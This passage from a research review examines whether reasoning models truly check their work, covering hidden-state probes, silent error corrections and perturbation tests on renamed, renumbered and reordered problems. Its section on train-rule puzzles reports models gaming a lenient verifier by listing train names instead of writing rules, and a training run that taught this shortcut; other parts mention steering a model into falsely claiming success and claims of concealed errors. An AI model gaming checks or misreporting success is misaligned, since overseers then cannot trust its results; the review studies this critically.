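With n = 10, q = 0.8, r = 0.3 and f = 0.2, the model needs about 16.7 attempts. If r falls to 0.1 and f rises to 0.5, it needs only 12.2. The check is worse overall, and the chance that all ten accepted steps are correct drops from 50% to 27%. But a model with a tight limit on attempts may earn more reward with the worse check, because it will run out of attempts less often.

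Under the same theory, even a shallow check can be useful. With unlimited attempts, a check improves accuracy whenever r + f is below 1, which only requires it to be better than random.

### Whether hidden states encode correctness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found that a network's internal state contains a lot of information about whether an answer is right, which wouldn't be expected if the network only matched surface features. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues of the multiples-of-5 verifier.) They split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and "double-check", took the network's state at the end of each piece, and trained a small probe to predict from it whether the candidate answer there was correct. They used five models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and QwQ-32B, which was itself trained with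 reinforcement learning.

The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, was generally above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. It was above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME. For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the probe predicted whether the next answer would be right with about 65% accuracy when the model had written only a tenth of the piece leading up to it, and with 79% accuracy at the answer itself.

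The models don't make full use of this information. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe was 85% confident in an answer, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at about 88%. Much of the checking after that point was unnecessary, as in the traces Kang and colleagues examined.

The probe may detect that an answer is right, or just that the problem is easy. Answers to easy problems are mostly right, so a probe that detected only that a problem was easy would still score well. It could also save tokens by stopping the model early on those problems. The probes' poor transfer is consistent with this second possibility, since one trained on school arithmetic scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

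In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe of the network's internal state to predict whether a reasoning trace by Qwen2.5-3B would end in a wrong answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, and already 0.79 after the first step. A simple classifier given only the words of that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model detects its errors and conceals them. But the network's state also reflects the question, which the words of the first step may not, so the gap may partly come from information about the question.

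They then compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. In Qwen2.5-3B, wrong traces still scored higher for error, by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95. So the scores contain some information about the particular trace, but much of the 0.95 probably comes from difficulty. In the one reasoning model they tested, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the difference was in the opposite direction and not significant. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces, so this result is weak evidence either way.

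Another of their experiments points the same way. They sampled twelve traces per problem and let the probe choose one:

| How the answer was chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| By the probe | 62% | 70% |
| By majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| At least one trace was right | 88% | 91% |

The probe was little or no better than a random choice. A probe that mainly recognizes hard problems would be useless here, because all twelve traces are for the same problem.

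Yuan and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning by steering the model away from the "error" direction, which raised accuracy by at most 4 points. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The small gain shows that the direction is not a simple switch for better reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses the information in some other way.

In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with better labels. They trained a model of only 3 million parameters on CountDown puzzles with explicit backtracking, without reinforcement learning. A program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable, so the labels can change within a trace. Probes could predict this from the network's internal state, and by the end of a trace they predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers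 also used three methods to find directions in that state, but none of the directions consistently improved the model's reasoning when they pushed its state that way.

By contrast, Lee and colleagues easily steered a model into announcing success at 52 when the target was 46. Changing a model's verdict is apparently much easier than making the verdict true. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a related result in five models, where a probe detected planted errors almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98) but its score did not predict whether the error would reach the final answer.

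### Silent corrections in larger models

Lee and colleagues repeated their ablation on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. They switched off 552 of its 1,920 heads. Like the smaller model, it usually began by rejecting the right answer, but it then recovered with remarks such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Switching off a smaller set of 351 heads had a stronger effect, though still mostly a temporary one. The larger model evidently has other ways to recognize a solution, and in this case the recheck that began with "Wait" corrected its error.

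Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied error correction in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters by planting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the trace and letting the model continue. In one case, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning any mistake.

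This was common in the three DeepSeek models. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, the trace ended with a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of cases, and the models corrected the error within the trace in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the trace more often, in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases and 81.9% of the MATH-500 cases. It gave a right final answer after a wrong conclusion in the trace in 20.1% of the GSM8K cases and 10.8% of the MATH-500 cases.

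A model could produce this pattern by ignoring its trace and solving the problem again. Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by hiding the question, or by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", and the pattern persisted. Neither control is conclusive, because the trace may restate enough of the question for the model to solve it again, and a model can begin with that phrase and still ignore its trace.

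They also computed a "critique vector", the average difference between the network's states when it silently corrected an error and when there was no error. The words closest to it included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". They added this vector to the state, much as Zhao and colleagues did to make models use steps they had ignored. This made the models better at detecting errors, and subtracting the vector made them worse. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing the state changed the behaviour, and it counts against the idea that these models only imitate the language of checking.

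The models rarely corrected their own errors this way. Without planted errors, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in the trace on 17.5% of GSM8K problems and silently corrected about one in nine of these errors. These models would seldom make a mistake like the planted 3 + 4 = 6, so they can detect it with their own arithmetic. When a model makes its own mistake, the computation that could detect it may be the same one that produced it.

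## Tests on renamed, renumbered and new problems

Researchers can test a model using only its answers. They change a detail of a problem that should make no difference, such as a name, or one that should change the answer in a known way, such as the number of pens in a box, and check whether the model is still right. This is simpler than probing a network's internal state, which requires access to its weights. Outside researchers don't have that access for models such as GPT-5.

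### A rule about red cars

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But the model could also write that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. A verifier that checks only the labels will accept this answer because both labels are right, even though it isn't a rule.

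To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues developed Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which checks each answer against the original puzzle and then against a copy in which every train and car has a new name but the colours and other properties are unchanged. The two puzzles are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure. The rule about red cars passes both checks, but the list of names fails the second because the copy contains no train0. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The model answers only once, without access to the copy, so random variation between answers can't affect the comparison.

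They gave 1,000 puzzles to each of 14 models, one of which, GPT-5-mini, they ran at three levels of reasoning effort. This produced 8,000 answers on the ten easier levels of difficulty and 8,000 on the ten harder ones. They report 40 shortcuts on the easier levels and 458 on the harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort, each out of 1,000 puzzles. (The rows of their table add up to 41, 459 and 83 instead of 40, 458 and 84.)

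More effort also helped GPT-5-mini find real rules, so the number of puzzles it left unsolved fell as the number of shortcuts rose. The last column of this table takes that into account:

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Solved with a general rule | Shortcuts per 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts as a share of unsolved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 82% | 4 | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Presumably | 80% | 84 | 41% |
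| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | Presumably | 68% | 32 | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Presumably | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | Presumably | 47% | 368 | 69% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 39% | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 45% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | Presumably not | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumably not | 41% | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | No, according to Helff and colleagues | 47% | 0 | 0% |

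GPT-5-nano accounts for about three-quarters of the shortcuts. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini at high effort solved almost the same number of puzzles, but when GPT-5 failed to find a rule, it rarely used a list instead.

Writing such a list may be less deceptive than the word "gaming" suggests. The models earned no reward during these tests, and a list does meet the part of the instructions that asks them to cover every eastbound train and no westbound one. In one case, GPT-5 wrote a rule that strings together the names of individual cars. A model that has found no pattern but still has to write a rule might do this without any tendency to conceal, though Helff and colleagues see it as a sign that training favours concealment.

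### Whether only RLVR models do this

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only in models they classify as trained with RLVR, and concluded that the behaviour is specific to such models. One objection is that most of the comparison models are older and weaker. GPT-4o, for example, solved 1% of the puzzles in the hardest quarter, while GPT-5 solved 50%.

Weakness can't fully explain the shortcuts, though. GPT-4.5 and the chat version of GPT-5 solved 41% and 60% of the puzzles without shortcuts, while GPT-5-nano solved 47% and produced 368 shortcuts. But these models differ in more than RLVR. GPT-5-nano wrote about 6,200 tokens per puzzle and GPT-4.5 only about 400, so the cause could be long reasoning or some other difference in training. The labels for which OpenAI models had RLVR are also presumptions. OLMo-3 32B, which did have RLVR, produced no shortcuts, so RLVR alone is not enough to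 cause them.

Helff and colleagues describe the Ministral models as reasoning models trained without RLVR, which could have made them the best comparison, but Mistral's report, *Ministral 3* (2026), doesn't describe any such model. Mistral released a base model, an Instruct version and a Reasoning version at each size. It trained the Instruct version on example responses and then on a second model's preferences between pairs of responses. It trained the Reasoning version on reasoning traces and then with GRPO, starting with mathematics, code and visual problems that came with answers.

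Helff and colleagues don't say which version of the Ministral models they tested. If it was the Reasoning version, a model trained with this kind of reinforcement learning produced no shortcuts, which is evidence against their claim. If it was the Instruct version, it was not a reasoning model, and the comparison has the same problem as the one with GPT-4.5. The Instruct version seems more likely, because the Ministral models wrote only about 1,500 to 3,500 tokens per puzzle, compared with 15,000 to 18,000 for the OLMo models.

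In either case, their lack of shortcuts means little. Ministral 3 14B wrote syntactically valid answers to only about 50% of the puzzles, and it solved 47% of all the puzzles. That leaves about 30 puzzles in 1,000 where its answer was valid but not a correct general rule, so it had very few chances to produce a shortcut that the first check would accept.

### Two training runs with different verifiers

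A training experiment provides much better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles in two runs of about 500 steps each. The only difference was that the verifier checked the labels on the original puzzle in one run and on the renamed copy in the other.

The researchers scored both models with both verifiers throughout. In the run with the original puzzles, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed copies levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. The model had stopped getting better at finding rules and was earning more reward from answers that worked only for those particular trains. In the run with renamed copies, the gap stayed close to zero.

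One run of each kind can't establish how large the gap would usually be. But only the verifier differed, so the result is good evidence that a verifier that accepts lists can teach a model to write them. Both models learned from verifiable rewards, but only the one with the lenient verifier learned the shortcut, so RLVR does not always teach it. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR than OLMo-3 32B in the same set-up, produced 13 shortcuts, while the earlier model produced none. This fits the same explanation, although 13 in 1,000 is a small number.

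### New numbers in competition problems

Renaming the people or objects in a mathematics problem can't expose a memorized answer, because the answer is usually a number that doesn't depend on names. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) changed the numbers instead in *VAR-MATH*. They took problems from three American competitions (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), replaced constants with variables where they could, and worked out each answer as a formula.

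In one problem, Alicia and Beth live 45 miles apart and cycle towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. They meet 27 miles from Alicia's city. In the new version, Alicia's speed is a, Beth's is b = 30 − a, and the answer is

45 × a / (a + b)

If Alicia rides at 10 miles per hour and Beth at 20, the answer is 15. A model that has memorized 27 will get this wrong, but one that can work out the answer should be as likely to solve this version as the original.

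Yao and colleagues generated up to five variants of each problem and scored them in two ways. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities that a model answers each of five variants correctly, then

average score = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5

strict score = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every variant. The researchers recommend this score and use it for their main results. Six 7-billion-parameter models scored between 36.9% and 78.6% on the original AMC problems, but between 2.0% and 57.0% on the variants.

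Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, had the lowest score in each range and was not trained with reinforcement learning. The five models that were scored 58.3% to 78.6% on the originals and 28.9% to 57.0% on the variants. Yao and colleagues also report an average relative decline of 47.9% for "RL-trained models", but this average includes the base model, which had the largest decline. Without the base model, the average is 38.5%.

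### What strict scoring adds to the drop

The strict score penalizes any inconsistency across variants, so a model that has memorized nothing can still have a strict score much lower than its average score. If the model has an independent 80% chance of solving each of five variants, it will solve all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A model that solves every variant of four problems out of five, and no variant of the fifth, also averages 80%, but its strict score is 80% too.

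Models can be very inconsistent even when the question stays the same. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 100 workshop questions 20 times each. It solved 44 of them at least once, but only 15% of all its attempts were correct. It solved 19 of those 44 no more than three times each. If a test required five correct answers in a row, the model would almost always fail those 19, even with the same wording and numbers.

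A fair baseline for the strict score would therefore be five attempts at the original problem, all of which must be right. Yao and colleagues instead compare it with the ordinary score on the original problem. Their average score makes it possible to separate the effect of the new numbers from the effect of the stricter rule. These are the AMC results for seven of the models:

| Model | Original problems | Variants, average score | Variants, strict score | Points lost with new numbers | Further points lost with strict scoring |
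|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% | 14.2 | 20.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6% | 54.4% | 36.8% | 11.2 | 17.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 1.9 | 15.0 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 2.8 | 20.9 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% | 6.6 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 96.4% | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| o4-mini-high | 100.0% | 98.2% | 93.4% | 1.8 | 4.8 |

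For every model, strict scoring accounts for more of the drop than the new numbers do. Skywork-OR1 and Light-R1 also lose less with new numbers than the standard deviations of their original scores, 5.4 and 6.3 points.

The base model's loss of 14.2 points probably involves memorization, since Wu and colleagues' partial-prompt tests had already shown that this model can complete many MATH-500 problems from memory. But new numbers can also lower a score in other ways, for example by making the arithmetic harder. DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 5.1 points with new numbers on AIME 2025, even though those problems are newer than its base model. That loss may be due to harder numbers or to chance.

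The gains from RLVR carried over almost completely to variants of the AMC problems with different answers. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 58.9 points higher than its base model on the original problems and, on average, 58.3 points higher on the variants. Oat-Zero-7B's advantage over Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 28.7 points on the originals and 31.7 on the variants.

Memorized answers can't explain this, but better formatting or a better choice of method could, because Qwen's base models often score poorly with an unsuitable prompt. The paper's results are therefore poor evidence for its suggestion that reinforcement learning risks reinforcing memorization, and these two comparisons are evidence against it.

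Stronger models also scored lower on the harder AIME 2025 problems when the numbers were changed. The average score fell from 93.4% to 87.0% for o4-mini-high and from 81.5% to 75.2% for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Their strict scores were 76.7% and 61.3%.

### Newer models and deliberately difficult variants

Results for newer models vary widely. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the structure of the text in AIME problems in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 53% for Nemotron-7B. The paper concludes that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to the way problems are usually presented.

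Claude Opus 4.6, a strong proprietary model, also lost 52%, which the paper calls an anomaly. A model can fail such a test because it has trouble reading the altered text, in which case the result is little evidence of how it solves problems it can read. The small losses for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are easier to interpret, because they mean that those two models can't depend much on the usual layout.

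A model whose average accuracy falls only slightly can still do much worse on particular problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on one competition problem fell from 100% to 60% when the problem was reworded without changing its meaning. This is one of a few examples the paper gives to show that such failures exist, so it doesn't show how common they are.

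Researchers can also search for the variants that cause the most trouble. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, did this with templates for word problems. In one template, a cook peels some number of shrimps per minute and sautés them in batches, and the question is how long a given quantity will take. With 90 shrimps, 6 peeled per minute and batches of 30 that take 10 minutes each, the answer is

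90 / 6 + (90 / 30) × 10 = 45 minutes

The researchers collected the model's correct responses to other variants of the same template and averaged its internal state over each response. They looked for names and numbers that moved the model's state as far as possible from these averages. The variants they found lowered accuracy up to five times as much as randomly chosen ones. A random sample, such as the one in VAR-MATH, can therefore make a model look more reliable than it is.

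The search partly guarantees this result, however, because it selects variants on which the model's response already looks unlike a correct one. The model always chose its most likely next token, so it would give the same response when the researchers scored it. The larger drop shows that bad cases exist, but a user who picked numbers at random would encounter them much less often. In the examples that Mondorf and colleagues examined, responses at a moderate distance from the correct ones typically contained small arithmetic errors, and severe failures were common only at large distances. The small errors suggest unreliable calculation more than a missing method. The study covers only older models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families.

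### Logic problems with invented words

A model could pass all these tests with a stored method for each familiar type of problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained models on logic problems that a program had generated from scratch and designed to contain no surface cues. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who developed TRACE.) A very small problem of this type might look like this:

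- Alice is bimon.
- If Alice is bimon, then Alice is tasel.
- If Alice is tasel, then Alice is corup.
- If Alice is dorim, then Alice is fenak.

The model has to choose which of several statements follows from the facts. "Alice is corup" follows, but "Alice is fenak" doesn't, because nothing establishes that she is dorim.

The program starts with four candidate conclusions and works backwards, adding facts and rules until each conclusion has a complete proof of a chosen depth. It then breaks three of the four proofs by removing or negating something at a random point. It also adds a few irrelevant rules, shuffles the facts and the candidates, and uses random strings as words, with new strings for each problem. The vocabulary and the order shouldn't reveal the answer, and knowledge of the world doesn't help. The researchers checked 1,000 problems from each set-up with Z3, an automated theorem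 prover, which confirmed every answer.

Qwen3-4B was trained with a variant of GRPO and received a reward only when it gave the right choice in the required format. The most complex problems used "and", "or", "not" and rules that apply to anyone. On those with a depth of up to 8, where guessing would give 25%, accuracy rose from 34% to 90% in 98 training steps.

The researchers also ran the controls that the experiments with random rewards call for:

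| Training | Accuracy on new logic problems | Average on eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for the right answer | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for the format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

The eight other benchmarks cover mathematics and science. The training contained no such problems, so the model can't have improved by memorizing their answers. Training to a depth of 14 raised the average further, to 60.1%. The single control run with random rewards gives no sign that this gain would have appeared without correct rewards, but it is not conclusive, because earlier experiments showed that the effect of random rewards varies between runs. Training the model to imitate correct proofs, by contrast, produced the best score on the logic problems but badly damaged its performance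 on everything else.

The precautions against surface cues don't prove that none remain. The way training time grew with depth is further evidence against them. Wang and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to reach 90% accuracy was roughly

T = c × D^γ

where D is the depth of the proofs and c is a constant. The exponent γ was 1.05 for simple chains of "if-then" rules and 2.60 for the most complex problems. Doubling the depth therefore takes about twice as many steps in the first case and six times as many in the second. A cue that gave away the answer should be about as easy to learn at any depth.

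The trained models' accuracy falls as proofs become deeper than those in training, and it approaches chance at about three times the training depth. A surface cue or a fully reliable procedure should have kept working on deeper problems, but a procedure with a small error rate at each step can produce this decline. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete 50 steps without an error 36% of the time and 150 steps 5% of the time.

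### Checking the written steps with a theorem prover

In these problems, a program can determine whether a given statement follows from the facts, so Wang and colleagues could check the traces without the kind of language-model judge that made CoT-Pass@k unreliable. They sampled 2,000 responses from the model trained to depth 8 and examined the 1,768 with correct answers. These averaged 50.5 factual statements each, and 94.6% of the statements followed from the facts in the problem. In 89.4% of the responses, the statements before the final answer were enough to establish it.

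This is much better than the mostly wrong "sorted" lists in the scheduling experiments, and it shows that an outcome reward can lead to mostly valid written reasoning. However, responses with right answers still contained an average of about 2.7 statements each that did not follow. Some of these may be suppositions that the automatic check mistook for claims, although it was designed to skip them.

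The audit can't show whether the answers depended on these statements, because the researchers did not alter any of them.

One example shows how much self-checks can differ. The task is to count the whole numbers k from −500 to 500 for which log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one real solution. Both the original model and the trained one turned the equation into a quadratic and looked for values of k that give it a single root. The original model found k = 0 and k = 8, asked whether there were any other values, repeated its first argument and answered 2. It was wrong in all eight attempts.

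The trained model ruled out k = 0, noted that one value seemed too few, and wrote "Wait". It then considered quadratics with two roots, only one of which is allowed in the original equation. This added every negative value of k and gave the correct total of 501. The trained model was right in seven of eight attempts. Both models wrote what looks like a check, but only the trained model's led to a new case. The researchers selected this example, so it can't show how often training had such an effect.

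### Problems that nobody had solved

New questions may not stay new for long. When the 100 questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* were first tested, 41 were not solved by any model. The paper reports that in September 2026, four months after the workshop, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 of the 100 with one attempt at each. Memorization is unlikely to explain all of this progress, but by then the questions or their answers could have reached a model's training data. An open mathematical problem is better for ruling out recall because it has no known solution to leak.

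*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt each at 68 conjectures, with a nominal budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another with a counterexample. Its other 66 attempts reached the spending limit without a verified solution, and the other four models resolved none. Even one success shows that a model can solve a problem whose solution it could not have memorized, though a low success rate matters for measuring ability.

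The proof rules out more shallow explanations than the counterexample does. Unlike a numerical answer, a proof can't pass with a right conclusion and invalid steps, because the verifier has to check the argument itself. The model could have found the counterexample by trying many possibilities until one worked, with little understanding of why the conjecture fails, but it could not have recalled it as a known answer.

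A good verifier is as important here as in the train puzzles. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) includes unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. It also requires solutions to pass a separate compliance checker, presumably to exclude those that satisfy the verifier but break the rules of the problem. Of the models it tested, only GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol made important progress on the unsolved problems.

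These successes show that current models can do more than recall answers or match surface features, but models may still use shortcuts on other tasks. GPT-5 found general rules for 82% of the train puzzles but still listed names in four cases. A model that solves an open problem may also use techniques it learned from published proofs, as mathematicians do.

These results also don't show that the model's written self-checks detected its errors. The external verifier decides which solutions count, so a model could label several faulty proofs correct in its trace before producing one that passed. To find out whether the self-checks helped, researchers could compare the model's verdicts on its own drafts with the verifier's, much as Luo and colleagues did with agents' solutions to computer tasks. They could also suppress the self-checks and see whether the model solved fewer problems.

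## Tests with reordered, irrelevant or misleading input

The right answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't depend on the order of the options, and 17 × 24 is still 408 if someone adds an irrelevant remark about cats. So besides changing the names and numbers in a problem, researchers can test models by reordering its parts, adding irrelevant text or attaching false hints.

Older language models also fail these tests, so a wrong answer to an altered question is not by itself evidence about reinforcement learning. The best comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning. Most studies instead switch off a trained model's reasoning, which isolates the effect of writing a reasoning trace while the network keeps everything else it learned from reinforcement learning.

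### Shuffled answer options

Older models were very sensitive to the order of answer options. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier work that found performance losses of 13% to 75% when the options were reordered. According to *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. In *SATA-BENCH* (2025), where models must select every option that applies, shuffling the options lowered Claude 3 Haiku's exact-match score by 24 points.

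Reasoning models have done much better. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each model saw the five options once in their original order and once shuffled. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Questions right in only one of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
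| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% |

For the two small models, most of the changes in the last column are probably ordinary variation between attempts rather than effects of order. These models gained about as many right answers as they lost, and they are also inconsistent when the order stays the same. The 7-billion-parameter model tried each unshuffled question five times and gave the same answer every time on only 35% of the questions.

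The questions are old enough to have been in the models' training data. A model that remembered only the letter of each answer would have lost accuracy when the letters changed, but no model did. However, Ku shuffled the answers and switched off reasoning in separate experiments, so we can't tell from these results whether reasoning made the models robust.

Some recent models still change their answers when the options in a longer list are reordered. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) studies what it calls System One models, after psychology's term for fast, intuitive judgment. Shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the options to which the model gave almost no probability, while keeping the plausible ones in place, still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of answers, respectively. A preference for certain letters or positions can't explain these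 changes, because the plausible options kept the same letters and positions.

### Reordered premises

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested premise order with puzzles about people in a row. A short one might be:

- Amy is in front of Bob.
- Bob is in front of Cal.
- Cal is in front of Dan.

The question for the model is whether Amy is in front of Dan. A second version shuffles the statements and turns some of them round, so the first might become "Bob is behind Amy". The answer is still yes. The rows came in nine lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of puzzles at each length.

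For the GPT models, shuffling alone changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Also turning the statements round lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, so the wording mattered much more than the order. When the puzzles used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%.

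More reasoning removed nearly all of this sensitivity in GPT-5.4:

| Reasoning effort | First version right | Second version right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

In a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94.0% of the first versions right but 65.0% of the second. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented these puzzles, so the extra length may not be the only cause of the drop.

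Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that a model had followed the chain. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the row, and each of them appears in only one statement. A model that finds "Amy is in front of Bob" can infer that Amy is at the front and ignore everyone else. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. A model that used it reliably would pass both versions.

They also provide a comparison from before and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on other relations and tested it on "in front of" and "behind":

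| Training | First version right | Second version right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (three variants) | 54.5% to 56.4% | 54.5% to 56.6% | 56.6% to 58.3% |
| GRPO | 81.2% | 75.1% | 73.3% |

The fine-tuned models scored 100% on the relations they had practised, but that ability didn't carry over to others. The ability learned with GRPO did, at least for shorter rows. With 256 people or more, the GRPO-trained model's two answers agreed no more often than expected by chance, given its overall proportions of "yes" and "no". The reward also included a bonus for agreement between different versions of a puzzle, so an ordinary outcome reward might not have the same effect. The GRPO figures come from the better of two runs.

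Order can matter more in other settings. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) reports that reordering GSM8K questions in Hindi and Malayalam lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 33.1 points, depending on the model, language and prompt. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that people, too, often draw different conclusions when the same premises are reordered. In most of the models it tested, reversing the premises made human-like fallacies significantly less common.

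### Options without the question

If a model can pick the right option without seeing the question, the options themselves must contain some clue. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tried this with 12 models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. These are some of the results on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%:

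| Model | Options only, without reasoning | Options only, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% |

When given only the answer options, the models do far better than chance, but mostly without needing to reason. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 when the model was given the whole question and in only 15 when it was given just the options. More reasoning effort made GPT-5 Mini's traces longer but raised its options-only accuracy only slightly.

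Some of the clues are clearly shortcuts. One question asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle as the odd one out and was wrong.

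Other strategies take more skill. Balepur and colleagues read 180 traces from three models that saw only the answer options, and found that the models often recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Some of these questions may have been in the training data, though no guess reproduced the original wording.

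In a statistical model of the ARC results, traces that contained shallow cues also had about half the odds of a right answer (coefficient −0.70, e^−0.70 ≈ 0.5). There was no clear effect on MMLU. This analysis relies on what the models wrote, which may leave out cues they used, but the traces passed several basic checks. For example, when the researchers duplicated an option or replaced one with nonsense, the models either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

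Balepur and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on the answers. When the model saw only the options, GRPO did not give much better results than fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning didn't seem to make the model particularly good at exploiting the options. And a model that can exploit the options doesn't necessarily do so when it has the question. In the traces for complete questions, shallow remarks usually came after the model had worked out the answer.

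### A sentence about cats

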